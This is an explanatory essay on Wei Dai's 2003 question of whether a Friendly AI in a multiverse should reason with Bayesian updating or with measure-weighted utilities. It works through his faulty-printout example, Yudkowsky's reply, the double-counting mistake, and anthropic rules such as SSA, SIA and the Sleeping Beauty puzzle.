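# Should a Friendly AI use Bayesian or measure-based probabilities in a multiverse?

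## The question and the ideas it needs

A multiverse is a reality large enough that an observer's exact situation occurs in it many times, whether in distant regions of space, in other branches of a quantum process or in other universes. An agent that believes it lives in a multiverse has to work out what it can learn from its observations when almost any observation is made by someone somewhere. It also has to work out whose interests its choices affect, since its exact copies make the same choices. In February 2003 the computer engineer Wei Dai described two types of agent that handle these problems differently. One revises its probabilities each time it observes something, as Bayesian statistics prescribes. The other keeps its probabilities fixed and treats an observation as information about how much of the multiverse its choice affects. Dai (2003), in *Re: Parallel Universes*, ended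 by wondering which type a "Friendly AI" would be, meaning a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals and actions benefit humanity.

The difficulty arises even in ordinary measurement. Suppose an AI measures a constant of nature and gets a reading of 5. In a small world, it would conclude that the constant is probably close to 5, since an instrument seldom reads 5 when the true value is 7. In a large enough world, some instrument does read 5 when the true value is 7, in front of an AI with the same program and memories. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) asked what could count as evidence against a cosmological theory if the world is so big that observers make every possible observation.

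Identical programs in identical states produce the same output, so an AI that acts on the reading 5 is in effect acting in every laboratory where a copy of it has read 5. Those laboratories are common if the constant is 5, and rare but still present if it is 7. The AI could be choosing for the people in its own laboratory or for everyone its copies can affect, and it is not obvious that both lead to the same choice.

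### Friendly AI

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it for behaviour that benefits and does not harm humans, in AI systems at least advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition describes the system's behaviour without specifying a mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. It also leaves much of what Friendliness requires unspecified. The short summary Yudkowsky usually gave other people included the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which does not settle whether pain in another branch of the multiverse counts.

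Yudkowsky ruled out designs that work only if the AI believes something false, because he expected them to fail in the long run. So a builder who thinks the multiverse is real cannot avoid Dai's question by persuading the AI that its universe is small.

He also distinguished aims from facts. On an imaginary planet, two political parties disagree about which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters the left, but both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller adopts this shared aim, finds out which side is safer and sends the cars there. The aim comes from the people, and the rest is a factual matter. Much of the difficulty in Dai's question comes from a quantity called measure, which could belong with either the aims or the facts.

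### Expected utility and Bayes's rule

The standard way of combining aims with beliefs is to maximise expected utility. For each action *a*, the agent takes every outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies its probability by a number *U(o)* for how good it is, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 whatever the weather, and going without is worth 10 on a dry day and −5 on a wet one. Going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is less than 6, so the walker takes the umbrella.

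The 0.3 is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayes's rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis *H* once the agent has evidence *E*:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The rule follows from the usual definition of conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates with a die. The probability of rolling a 1, given that the roll is odd, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. Suppose the walker now hears a forecast of rain from a station that forecasts rain before 80% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. The overall chance of a rain forecast was 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. The walker's credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.31, about 0.77, and the expected utility of going without an umbrella falls to about −1.6. A dry forecast would have cut the credence to about 0.09, and the walker could have left the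 umbrella at home.

The credence changed because the evidence had a probability of 80% under one hypothesis and 10% under the other. In a multiverse that difference can vanish. Let *E* be "some laboratory reads 5". In a big enough world *E* is certain whether the constant is 5 or 7, so the two likelihoods cancel, the new credence equals the old one, and no experiment can teach anyone anything. Hardly anyone accepts that, so the evidence has to be something narrower, like "I read 5", and its likelihood has to be something like the share of observers who read 5 if the hypothesis is true.

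The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Parallel Universes* (Scientific American, 2003) that cosmologists already reason this way. When they reject a spherical universe with 99.9% confidence because spots in the cosmic microwave background look too small, they mean that in a spherical universe fewer than one in 1,000 Hubble volumes would show spots that small. A Hubble volume is the region from which light has had time to reach a given observer. The confidence level therefore refers to a proportion of Hubble volumes, most of which nobody on Earth will ever see.

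### Four levels of multiverse, and copies made by computers

The relevant population depends on the multiverse. Tegmark sorted the candidate multiverses into four levels in the magazine article and, more technically, in *Parallel Universes* (2003).

Level I is ordinary space, continued far enough, and the argument that it contains copies is based on counting. In a toy universe with room for four particles, each either present or absent, matter has 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, so any collection of more than 16 such universes contains a repeat. A Hubble volume has room for about 10¹¹⁸ particles, so the number of possible arrangements is enormous but finite. If space is infinite and evenly filled with matter, and the early universe scattered that matter at random, then every arrangement recurs. Tegmark estimated that the nearest exact copy of a given person is about 10 to the power 10²⁸ metres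 away.

Physicists accept that the universe is expanding and evenly filled with matter. The claim that it is infinite is a common extrapolation. Bostrom noted that standard Big Bang cosmology implies an infinite world if the universe is open or flat, but Tegmark acknowledged that a doughnut-shaped space would have a finite volume. Observations can rule out small spaces of that sort, but not all of them.

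Level II adds other bubbles of space. Inflation is the theory that space stretched very fast early on. In the version called chaotic eternal inflation, the stretching always continues somewhere but stops in separate bubbles. Each bubble is an infinite Level I multiverse, and the constants of physics can differ from one bubble to the next. Tegmark thought this would explain why the constants in our universe suit life. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), selection within a multiverse received 20 of 81 answers (25%) as the explanation for the constants, and brute facts that need no further explanation received 26, though some participants answered more than once. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), a larger poll of physicists through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*, found that several supposed consensus positions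 had only narrow majorities or pluralities, which is a reason to distrust claims of consensus in this area generally.

Level III is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, a die whose outcome is purely quantum lands on every face, each in a sixth of the resulting universes. This follows if the wave function, the mathematical object that describes a quantum system, always evolves by the Schrödinger equation and never collapses to a single outcome. Physicists accept the equation but disagree about whether it always applies. *Nature* polled more than a thousand researchers in 2025, and CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reported that many worlds came third. The Copenhagen interpretation, which puts the act of measurement at the centre of the theory, came first, followed by views on which the quantum state expresses an observer's knowledge.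 Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* put the many-worlds share at 15%, and ScienceAlert reported that only 24% of respondents felt confident in their chosen interpretation.

Tegmark considered the debate over Level III, the many worlds of quantum mechanics, an anticlimax because he thought its branches only repeat what Levels I and II already contain. If he is right, Dai's question still arises even if the many-worlds interpretation is false, because the question depends on there being copies, and infinite space would contain them too.

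At Level IV, the laws of physics vary. Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically as its own universe. Finney (2003), in *Existence vs non-existence*, described a similar proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which all computer programs exist and run. These ideas are speculative, but they are attractive partly because specifying all universes can take less information than specifying one. Tegmark argued that his proposal makes predictions, chiefly that our universe should be the most generic one consistent with our observations, but he conceded that defining "generic" is a severe problem.

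Computers can produce copies even without a multiverse. An operator can run one program on a thousand machines with the same input, and if the program is an AI, a thousand instances reach the same decision. For human minds the case remains hypothetical. Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer who wrote about these subjects for years, worried about whether running the same conscious program twice does anything that running it once does not. Finney (2003) had considered that re-runs might carry no moral weight, because it is so hard to distinguish re-running a computation from displaying a record of it. Tegmark's first two multiverse levels moved him toward the opposite view, though he still considered the question open. He reasoned that if the probability of an experience is proportional to the fraction of Earths on which it happens, identical Earths have to count separately, and then identical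 computations should too.

### Measure

Taking a fraction of observers is easy when there are finitely many, but with infinitely many, the answer depends on the order of counting. Half of the whole numbers are even when counted as 1, 2, 3, 4, but the even share approaches 100% when they are sorted digit by digit, as a word processor would sort them (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Tegmark used this example in Scientific American to explain why physicists have to give universes statistical weights, which mathematicians call a measure.

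A measure, in the basic mathematical sense, assigns a non-negative number to each collection of worlds, branches or observers. The number for two non-overlapping collections together is the sum of their separate numbers. If the total is scaled to 1, the measure obeys the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that length and mass also obey these axioms when scaled this way, though nobody considers length a kind of probability, so obeying the axioms is not enough to make a measure a kind of probability.

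Quantum mechanics supplies the clearest example. Suppose a quantum event determines whether a machine works correctly, and the wave function assigns the two outcomes numbers, called amplitudes, of about 0.995 and 0.1. Squaring these gives weights of 0.99 and 0.01. There is one branch of each kind, but the first has ninety-nine times the weight of the second. The case for squaring goes back to Hugh Everett, who proposed many worlds in 1957. *Re: Everett* (Finney, 1997) summarises his result that, over a long series of measurements, the observed frequencies match the squared amplitudes in all branches except a set whose total measure is zero. The argument still assumes that branches of measure zero do not matter.

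The 0.99 could be the chance of finding oneself in such a branch, an amount of existence, or the degree to which an agent cares about what happens there. In his January 2003 message, Finney leaned towards existence and suggested that more of it is arguably better for whoever has it. Finney (2005), in *Re: Many worlds theory of immortality*, added that copying a mind within one universe doubles its measure, while a quantum split leaves its measure unchanged. He was replying to Jesse Mazer, who had asked what the doubling was relative to, since copying an entire planet would not change anyone's share of the total.

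### Facts that vary between branches and facts that do not

Some credences match the weights on worlds. Before a fair quantum coin lands, an observer gives heads a credence of 0.5, and on the many-worlds view, branches with half the total weight contain heads. A random fault in a machine similarly happens in some branches and not in others, so uncertainty about it is empirical.

The millionth binary digit of pi, by contrast, is the same in every branch, and anyone with enough computing time could find it without observing the world. A person who has not computed it can sensibly give 0 and 1 a credence of 0.5 each, but the digit is not 0 in half of the multiverse and 1 in the other half. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. The digit is also the same throughout a Level IV multiverse. A universe with a strange geometry may contain circles whose circumference is not pi times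 the diameter, but the number pi, as mathematics defines it, has the same digits there.

Standard probability theory does not easily accommodate such doubts. Its axioms, applied to sentences, give probability 1 to every logical truth and to everything that follows from premises that are certain. A reasoner who was certain of the axioms of arithmetic and obeyed the probability axioms perfectly would therefore be sure of every digit of pi. No physical machine can be sure of them all, so an AI will hold credences about arithmetic that the standard theory does not allow. Dai's example combines the two sorts of uncertainty, since his agents read a digit of pi from a computer that errs in 1% of branches.

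### How the question arose

Dai posted it to the Extropians mailing list, a forum of technological optimists whose prominent members, according to *A double feature on the Extropians*, included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney and Dai. Dai had also created the everything-list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist (Dai 1998, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*). He had already posted a forerunner of the problem there, in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (Dai 2001). It imagined a non-sentient oracle, perhaps built to maximise social welfare, that first locates every instance of itself that has significant measure and is about to answer the same question. Tegmark's paper appeared on 7 February 2003, and within days the Extropians had a thread with the same title, "Parallel Universes". On 10 February Yudkowsky wrote that probabilities seem to be the same for an agent trying to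 control its own future as for one concerned with the whole of a timeless reality. Dai replied the next day that they must work differently for the two agents, and Yudkowsky (2003) answered about an hour later.

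## Two ways to reason from one unreliable printout

Yudkowsky's remark was about whether choices matter if every possible universe exists, since every possible experience would then happen somewhere anyway. He thought they still matter as long as experiences have a measure of relative frequency, because choices affect how common happy experiences are compared with unhappy ones.

He then compared two kinds of agent. An "egoist-temporalist" tries to control what happens next on its own timeline. An "altruist-Platonist" thinks of reality as timeless and cares how often things go well across all of it. It sees its decision as the output of a mathematical process that many physical systems carry out. In the passage Dai quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that "the probabilities and goal dynamics seem to stay the same" for both.

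Dai had argued over a similar contrast a month earlier, in a January 2003 exchange titled *Quantum Decision Theory*. A correspondent named Tim May wrote that he optimises as best he can in the only universe he will ever have contact with, and assumes that his counterparts do the same in theirs. Dai replied that May might well be a "local optimizer", but that the larger question was whether rationality also allows an agent to optimise across all branches. The printout case compares the beliefs of one agent of each kind.

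### The case

An agent sees a computer printout of what is supposed to be the millionth binary digit of pi, which Dai calls X. The computer is slightly faulty and gives the wrong digit in 1% of the branches of the multiverse. The agent has to guess X, and gets a reward for a correct guess or a roughly equal punishment for a wrong one. The printout shows 0. The agent knows nothing else about X and can't compute it in its head.

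Both agents start with a credence of 0.5 that X is 0, and both end up guessing 0. The egoist-temporalist gets there by Bayes's rule, so it is a Bayesian reasoner. The printout had a probability of 0.99 of showing 0 if X is 0, and a probability of 0.01 if X is 1. Its new credence is

P(X = 0 | printout shows 0) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

and its expected utility is

EU(guess 0) = 0.99 × U(reward) + 0.01 × U(punishment)

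If the reward is worth 1 and the punishment −1, guessing 0 is worth 0.98 and guessing 1 is worth −0.98.

The altruist-Platonist is a measure-based reasoner, and its credence stays at 0.5. Let *m* be its measure before it looks at the printout. If X is 0, the copies of it that now see a 0 have a measure of 0.99m, because the computer works in 99% of branches. If X is 1, they have a measure of only 0.01m, because a 0 appears only where the computer has failed. All of these copies make the same guess, so

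EU(guess 0) = 0.5 × U(0.99m people rewarded) + 0.5 × U(0.01m people punished)

If each person's reward counts as 1 and each punishment as −1, this comes to 0.495m − 0.005m = 0.49m. Guessing 1 comes to −0.49m.

Both calculations use the number 0.99, which is a degree of belief about pi for the Bayesian reasoner and a quantity of people for the measure-based reasoner. The measure-based reasoner's belief about pi is still an even split, but it prefers to guess 0 because that guess does a lot of good if it is right and very little harm if it is wrong.

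### Counting the printout twice

An agent could easily combine the two methods by accident. It might update its credence to 0.99, as statisticians recommend, and then multiply by the number of people its choice affects, as an impartial agent presumably should. Dai warned against this. The result would be

EU(guess 0) = 0.99 × U(0.99m people rewarded) + 0.01 × U(0.01m people punished)

which, in his words, "would weight the reward too heavily".

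Suppose there are 100 laboratories, each with its own printout, and the computer fails in exactly one. If X is 0, 99 laboratories see a 0, and if X is 1, only one does. The two values of X were equally likely beforehand, so for an agent that sees a 0, the odds in favour of X being 0 are 99 to 1. The agent can reach those odds by updating its credence and thinking about one laboratory, or by keeping its credence at one half and comparing 99 laboratories with one. An agent that does both multiplies 99 by 99 and gets odds of 9,801 to 1.

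A Bayesian reasoner would reach the same odds after seeing two independent printouts of 0, so the mixed calculation counts one printout twice.

Dai noted that the mistake makes no difference in his own example, where even the inflated odds favour guessing 0. He said it would matter elsewhere but gave no example. We can construct one by making the stakes unequal. Suppose an agent that sees a 0 can either bet that X is 0, gaining 1 per person if it is right and losing L per person if it is wrong, or decline and neither gain nor lose anything. For an AI, the bet might be a decision to rely on an unchecked calculation, which saves a little time if the calculation is correct and ruins a project if it isn't.

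The Bayesian reasoner values the bet at 0.99 − 0.01L, and the measure-based reasoner values it at 0.495m − 0.005mL. Both values are positive when L is below 99. A reasoner who mixes the two methods values the bet at 0.9801m − 0.0001mL, and accepts it for any loss below 9,801.

At L = 1,000 the mixture gives the bet a value of about +0.88m, so the agent accepts. Under the credence of 0.5 that the agent held before seeing the printout, the expected result is 0.495m − 5m, a loss of 4.505m. It is hard to defend accepting on the grounds that the agent knows better now if the people who see a 1 can make the matching bet that X is 1, because the same reasoning leads them to accept too. Whatever X is, 0.99m people then win 1 each and 0.01m people lose 1,000 each, for a total of −9.01m, so the policy is bad regardless of anyone's credence about pi.

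Double counting can also produce a wrong answer when the stakes are equal, if the initial credence is far from even. Suppose the question is whether three particular decimal digits of pi are all 7, so the initial credence should be 1 in 1,000. A program that errs in 1% of branches, whether or not the digits are all 7, reports that they are. Bayes's rule raises the credence only to about 9%, because false positives are ten times as common as true positives here, so the agent should guess that the report is wrong. An agent using the mixture also multiplies by the measure of copies, gets odds of almost 10 to 1 in favour of the report, and believes it.

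### When the two methods agree

The Bayesian reasoner's 0.98 and the measure-based reasoner's 0.49m differ only by a factor of 0.5m, which is the measure of people the agent could have expected, before anyone looked, to see a 0. This factor is the same whatever the agent guesses, so it can't change which guess is best.

This holds more generally. Let P(h) be the initial credence in a hypothesis *h*, let m(h) be the measure of copies that would have the agent's present observation if *h* were true, and let v(a, h) be what action *a* does for each of them. The measure-based reasoner adds up

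Σ P(h) × m(h) × v(a, h)

The Bayesian reasoner's updated credence in *h* is P(h) × m(h) / M, where M is the sum of P(h) × m(h) over all hypotheses. Its expected utility is therefore the measure-based total divided by M, so the two agents rank every action in the same order. The calculation assumes that the agent's total measure before the observation is the same on every hypothesis, as it is in Dai's case. If some hypotheses contain more observers than others, the Bayesian reasoner also needs a rule for self-location.

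The proof requires that value be proportional to the number of people affected and that the choice affect only people who have seen the same thing as the agent. If either condition fails, the methods can give different advice.

Proportional value is a substantive moral assumption, and some goals don't fit it. A person may want humanity to survive somewhere in the multiverse but care very little how many places it survives in. In an extreme case, all that counts is whether anyone at all gets the reward (+1) or the punishment (−c). Some copies see a 0 whichever value X has, so if they bet on 0, someone is certain to win when X is 0 and someone is certain to lose when X is 1. The measure-based reasoner values the bet at 0.5 − 0.5c, as it would have without the printout, and accepts only when c is below 1. The Bayesian reasoner, which has updated on the printout, values the bet at 0.99 − 0.01c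 and accepts whenever c is below 99. At c = 10, the first expects −4.5 and declines, while the second expects +0.89 and bets.

This disagreement comes from the multiverse. In a small world with one agent and one printout, the 1% error would probably never happen. An agent that planned its bets in advance would put the probability of winning at 0.495 and the probability of losing at 0.005, and it would accept at any c below 99, just as the Bayesian reasoner does. In the multiverse, the error certainly happens to someone, and a goal that depends on whether something ever happens gives rare events the same weight as common ones.

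Intermediate cases are probably more realistic. Suppose the value of rewarding a measure *x* of people grows as some power of *x*, and punishing any measure of people is L times as bad as rewarding the same measure is good. The table gives the largest L at which betting on 0 is the right choice according to each calculation. The Bayesian reasoner considers only its own reward and punishment, so its limit is 99 in every row.

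| How value grows with the measure of people affected | Bayesian reasoner | Measure-based reasoner | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (only whether anyone is affected) | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| With the square root | 99 | about 10 | about 985 |
| In proportion | 99 | 99 | 9,801 |
| With the square | 99 | 9,801 | 970,299 |

The measure-based reasoner's limit in the last row is 9,801, the same as the mixture's limit when value is proportional. So an agent that double counts behaves as if it thought helping twice as many people was four times as good. A builder who saw only the AI's choices might mistake an error in its probabilities for an unusual set of values, or the other way round.

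The condition about who is affected can fail even when value is proportional. Suppose all 100 laboratories are in one building, and the people who see a 0 bet on behalf of everyone in it, including those who see a 1. If X is 0, the bet gains 1 for each laboratory, a total of 100. If X is 1, the single laboratory with a faulty printout loses L for each of the 100. The same number of laboratories is now affected either way, so the measure-based reasoner again ignores the printout and bets only when L is below 1. A Bayesian reasoner thinking about its own laboratory still bets whenever L is below 99. At L = 10, it expects to gain 0.89, but the expected result for the whole building, calculated before the printouts arrive, is a loss of 450.

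Dai returned to this condition four years later in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007). He imagined a guess where answering "no" would leave his survivors with financial support in nine times as many universes as answering "yes". He would answer "no" and ignore the number of copies of himself in each universe, because it didn't affect the outcome he cared about. Nobody has been able to copy minds, so the measure of a person's experience and the measure of the outcomes that person brings about have been "strictly proportional". Dai thought it made sense to keep using ordinary subjective probabilities as long as that is true. This would explain why people find updating so natural and have had little reason to notice an alternative. An AI can be copied easily, so this proportionality is less secure for an AI than it has been for humans.

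### Why Dai called the second method alien

The measure-based reasoner never learns anything about mathematics from the outside world. Even if it looks up the millionth digit in a reference book, asks many mathematicians and runs the calculation on several computers, its credence that X is 0 stays at 0.5. According to Dai, such an agent uses empirical data only to work out its own current measure and the measures of the people it can affect, under each assumption about the mathematics. It changes the probabilities of those assumptions only through its own internal calculations. Dai found this "a very alien way of reasoning" and wasn't sure that any human could practise it in daily life.

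The agent's bets still respond to evidence. Suppose it sees three printouts whose errors are independent, and all three show 0. If X is 0, the measure of copies in this position is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × m, or about 0.97m. If X is 1, it is 0.000001m. For ordinary goals, the agent will now bet on 0 at odds of up to 970,299 to 1, exactly as a Bayesian reasoner would. Someone watching it bet would say it was nearly certain of the digit, but the agent would report an even credence and say that its choice matters far more if the digit is 0.

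People usually infer what someone believes from the odds at which that person will bet. A measure-based reasoner's betting odds combine a belief with a judgement about how much is at stake, so the odds alone don't reveal the belief. This would make such an AI harder to question. If its operators asked whether a theorem was true, they would presumably want the answer that its bets imply, and its separate credence would be of little use to them.

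Dai singled out mathematics because it remains uncertain even after an agent accepts that all possible universes exist. Whether this computer is faulty is then a question about the agent's location, since the agent is already sure that the computer works in some places and fails in others. The digits of pi are the same everywhere, so information about location can't settle them. In a smaller multiverse, some facts about physics would also be uncertain but the same everywhere. If a constant of nature has one value everywhere, an agent reasoning in Dai's second way would treat a measurement of it like the printout.

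The boundary between internal calculation and external data is also less clear than Dai's message suggests. An AI's own processor is a physical device that will make errors in some small fraction of branches. If the AI computes the millionth digit itself and gets 0, the copies that got 0 by mistake have a small but positive measure, just as they do when a separate machine does the work. Yet under Dai's rule, the AI may change its credence when it computes the digit itself but not when a separate machine does. A consistent designer could say that only a flawless computation counts as internal, but then no real machine would ever change its credence about arithmetic. Otherwise, the designer has to decide, perhaps somewhat arbitrarily, which parts of the hardware belong to the agent. This doesn't affect the bets as long as value is proportional and the choice affects only copies with the same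 information, but it matters for an AI with other goals.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2003) did not accept that an altruist-Platonist has to give up Bayes's rule. He distinguished "global" utility, which covers every observer in the multiverse, from "local" utility, which covers one. The local calculation is the Bayesian reasoner's, with a 0.99 probability of a reward and a 0.01 probability of a punishment. For the global calculation, he considered everyone who looks at a printout, including those who see a 1, and assumed that each guesses what the printout shows.

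His "Bayesian altruist-Platonist" sees a 0 and raises its credence that X is 0 to 0.99. If X is indeed 0, then 0.99m observers see a 0, guess 0 and get the reward, while 0.01m see a 1, guess 1 and get the punishment. If X is 1, the digits change places, but again 0.99m observers guess correctly and 0.01m do not. The result is the same on both hypotheses, so the credences of 0.99 and 0.01 add up to 1 and drop out:

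EU = 1 × U(0.99m rewarded) + 1 × U(0.01m punished)

If each reward is worth 1 and each punishment −1, that comes to 0.98m. This is twice Dai's figure of 0.49m because it includes the people who see a 1.

In this case the reply succeeds. An agent can update, care about everyone and still avoid double counting, because its updated credence no longer affects the total. The reply also shows that the names "egoist-temporalist" and "altruist-Platonist" each combine several positions that an agent could hold separately. "Egoist" and "altruist" describe whom an agent cares about, while "temporalist" and "Platonist" describe how it pictures reality. Neither pair obviously determines whether the agent should update.

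However, the reply depends on the symmetry of the example. In the earlier bet with a loss of 1,000, suppose that only the people who see a 0 receive the offer. If X is 0, 0.99m people win 1 each. If X is 1, 0.01m people lose 1,000 each. The people who see a 1 get nothing either way, so the two hypotheses no longer have the same result and the credences no longer cancel. An agent that weights these global outcomes by its updated credences gets 0.99 × 0.99m − 0.01 × 0.01m × 1,000, which is Dai's mistaken mixture, and it takes the bet. Yudkowsky introduced his derivation with "roughly speaking" and was addressing the case where everyone has to guess, but a designer would need to correct his formula before adopting it as a general rule.

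The agent can avoid the double counting by removing either of its two factors. It can return to its initial credences and count everyone its choice affects, as the measure-based reasoner does, or it can keep its updated credences and count its choice as only one copy's share of the joint result. Dai's later theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) took the first direction by leaving out explicit updating.

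Two days after Dai's message, Damien Broderick replied in the thread to another contributor's distinction between versions of the many-worlds interpretation that split observers between branches and versions that multiply them. Dai's figures fit the splitting versions, since 0.99m and 0.01m add up to the original m. Multiplying everyone by the same factor would leave the ratio at 99 to 1, so it wouldn't change the guess of an agent with proportional values.

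In his reply, Yudkowsky quoted Dai's message only up to the warning about double counting. He left out the remark about alien reasoning and the closing question about the Friendly AI, and responded to neither.

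## What Bayes's rule says when observers are copied

The Bayesian reasoner in Dai's case reached 0.99 because it took its evidence to be "I see a 0". If it had used only "someone sees a 0", it would have stayed at 0.5, because in a multiverse someone is certain to see a 0 whatever X is. Both updates apply Bayes's rule correctly. The rule doesn't give the probability of being one observer rather than another, so a Bayesian reasoner needs a separate rule for self-location.

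Neal gave an everyday example in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Researchers recruit between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely, and ask each of them to toss a coin three times in a separate room. One subject gets heads, tails, tails, and wonders how many other subjects there are. If her evidence is only that some subject got this sequence, her credence in a group of 20 rises from 5% to 6.9%, since a larger group is more likely to produce any given sequence. Neal, a statistician, thought this was wrong. He argued that her sequence shouldn't affect her credence, since everyone gets some sequence, but that her being recruited should, since a study with 20 places is 20 times as likely to include her as a study with one. On his view, her credence should be 9.5% for a group of 20 and 0.5% for a group of one.

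Hardly anyone would object to treating recruitment into the study as evidence, because people who are not recruited still exist. The dispute is about cases where a person who was not one of the observers would not exist at all.

### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observers in its reference class, which is the group it counts itself as belonging to, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer should treat its own existence as evidence that there are many observers. People who accept SIA normally combine it with SSA, so here "SIA" means the combination and "SSA" means self-sampling alone.

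Let P(h) be the credence in a hypothesis *h* on ordinary evidence, N(h) the number of observers in the reference class if *h* is true, and D(h) the number of them who have made exactly the agent's observation. The two rules give *h* these weights:

SSA: P(h) × D(h) / N(h)

SIA: P(h) × N(h) × D(h) / N(h) = P(h) × D(h)

The credence in each hypothesis is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The rules agree if N(h) is the same on every hypothesis, as in Dai's original case, where both give 0.99.

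Now suppose that X also determines how many observers there are. If X is 0, there are 100 laboratories, and if X is 1, there are 100,000. In either case 1% of the printouts are wrong. An agent that sees a 0 is one of 99 such agents if X is 0, and one of 1,000 if X is 1. Under SSA the weights for X being 0 and X being 1 are 0.5 × 0.99 and 0.5 × 0.01, so the credence that X is 0 is still 0.99. Under SIA the weights are 0.5 × 99 and 0.5 × 1,000, so the credence is 99/1,099, or about 0.09. The SIA agent was almost sure that X was 1 before it looked, and one printout with a 1% chance of error isn't enough evidence to reverse that.

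Each rule is more accurate by one measure. If every agent uses SSA and believes its printout, 99% of them are right whatever X is. If every agent uses SIA, they all guess that X is 1, so either everyone is right or nobody is. Averaged over the two values of X, 99% of observers are right under SSA and only 50% under SIA. But a larger number of observers are right under SIA, 50,000 on average compared with about 49,550 under SSA. Accuracy therefore can't decide between the rules until we choose whether to maximise the share or the number of observers who are right.

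The choice between SIA and SSA also affects whether the Bayesian reasoner agrees with the measure-based one. The SIA weights have the same form as the weights P(h) × m(h) that the measure-based reasoner gives outcomes. So if value is proportional and a decision affects only copies with the same information, a Bayesian reasoner that accepts SIA will make the same decisions as a measure-based reasoner, even when the hypotheses differ in how many observers they contain. In the example above, both see a 0 and guess 1, while a Bayesian reasoner that uses SSA guesses 0. The agreement between Dai's two agents therefore extends beyond his example, but only if the Bayesian agent accepts SIA.

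### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually compare the two rules using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Adam Elga published in 2000. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then give her a drug that makes her forget waking. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. If it landed heads, she sleeps until the experiment ends on Wednesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes and can't tell which day it is, what should her credence in heads be?

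If the reference class is Beauty's own awakenings, all of them seem the same to her, so D(h)/N(h) is 1 for both heads and tails, and SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. SIA doubles the weight of tails, because tails produces two awakenings, and gives heads 1/3. The philosopher David Lewis defended 1/2, arguing that Beauty knew she would wake up whatever happened, so waking gives her no new information. Elga defended 1/3. If the experimenters repeated the experiment every week for years, the coin would land heads in about half of the weeks, but only about a third of the awakenings would happen in those weeks.

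Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence if the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. Monday was certain given heads and had a probability of 1/2 given tails, so her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But Barlow (2025) points out in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that the experimenters always wake her on Monday, so they can leave the toss until Monday afternoon. Beauty would then have a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Some philosophers avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but they have to redefine conditional probability.

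Neal added a Prince who sleeps in the same room. The experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, and again erase his memory of Monday. If he wakes and finds Beauty awake, his credence in heads should be 1/3, because he had a 1/2 chance of finding her awake after heads and was certain to after tails. Beauty can talk to him and has the same information, so she seems to have no reason to disagree. If they use SSA with a reference class that contains both her awakenings and his, they agree on 2/5. If the class contains all human awakenings, they agree on approximately 1/3. SSA gives 1/2 only if Beauty excludes everyone else's awakenings from the reference class.

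The example without memory loss is probably more persuasive. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of two women in different ports (heads) or with both (tails). After heads, a guidebook he hasn't read determines which woman will be the mother. A child who knows this story, but not whether there is a sibling, should have a credence of 1/3 in being the only one, since the child's mother had an even chance of being chosen after heads and was certain to have a child after tails. The reasoning of Neal's mothers and Princes is uncontroversial because they exist however the coin lands. A defender of SSA can still deny that Beauty or the child can reason the same way, but then two people with the same information will permanently disagree about the coin.

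### Neal's rule

Neal thought both SSA and SIA were ad hoc, and proposed a rule he called full non-indexical conditioning. "Indexical" information is the kind expressed with words such as "I", "here" and "now". Under Neal's rule, an agent uses all of its evidence, including every memory, but treats it as showing only that someone with exactly those memories exists.

This evidence is more specific than "someone sees a 0", which teaches an agent nothing, because a person who sees a 0 also remembers a particular childhood and this morning's breakfast. If the chance that any given observer has all those memories is a tiny number ε, the chance that someone has them and sees a 0 is about 99ε if X is 0 and there are 100 laboratories, and about 1,000ε if X is 1 and there are 100,000. The ε cancels, so the credence that X is 0 is 0.09, as under SIA. With equal numbers of laboratories, it is 0.99.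 Neal's rule thus gives the same results as SIA without needing a reference class, as long as exact copies are unlikely.

In a large enough world, someone with these memories who sees a 0 is certain to exist whatever X is, so the credence that X is 0 goes back to 0.5. The table gives this credence for an agent that has seen a 0.

| Rule | Equal numbers of observers | A thousand times as many if X is 1 |
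|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting everyone who sees a printout | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SIA | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Neal's rule, exact copies very unlikely | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Neal's rule, exact copies certain | 0.5 | 0.5 |

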